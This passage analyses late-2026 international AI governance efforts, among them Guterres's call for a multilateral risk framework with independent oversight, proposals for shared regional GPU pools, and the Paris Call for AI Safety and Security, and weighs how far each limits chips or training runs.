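At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework within a year for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

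A universal regime would need independent verification, but Guterres did not propose a limit on compute and has no power to impose one. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. China says it prefers the UN as the main channel, which might help Guterres but doesn't commit Beijing to anything specific.

Participants in Barbados also wanted more chips for poorer countries. They proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of GPUs, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Under a policy of denial, such pools would be another place from which chips might be diverted. A universal regime could offer them, subject to inspection, as its equivalent of the NPT's civilian reactors. The MIRI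 agreement already allows members to use AI chips under supervision, but countries that own almost none may want a firmer promise of access.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Like the US–China dialogue and Guterres's proposal, the call does not restrict training runs or chips. Neither the United States nor China signed it, so even a binding version would have left out the two governments whose companies train the leading models.
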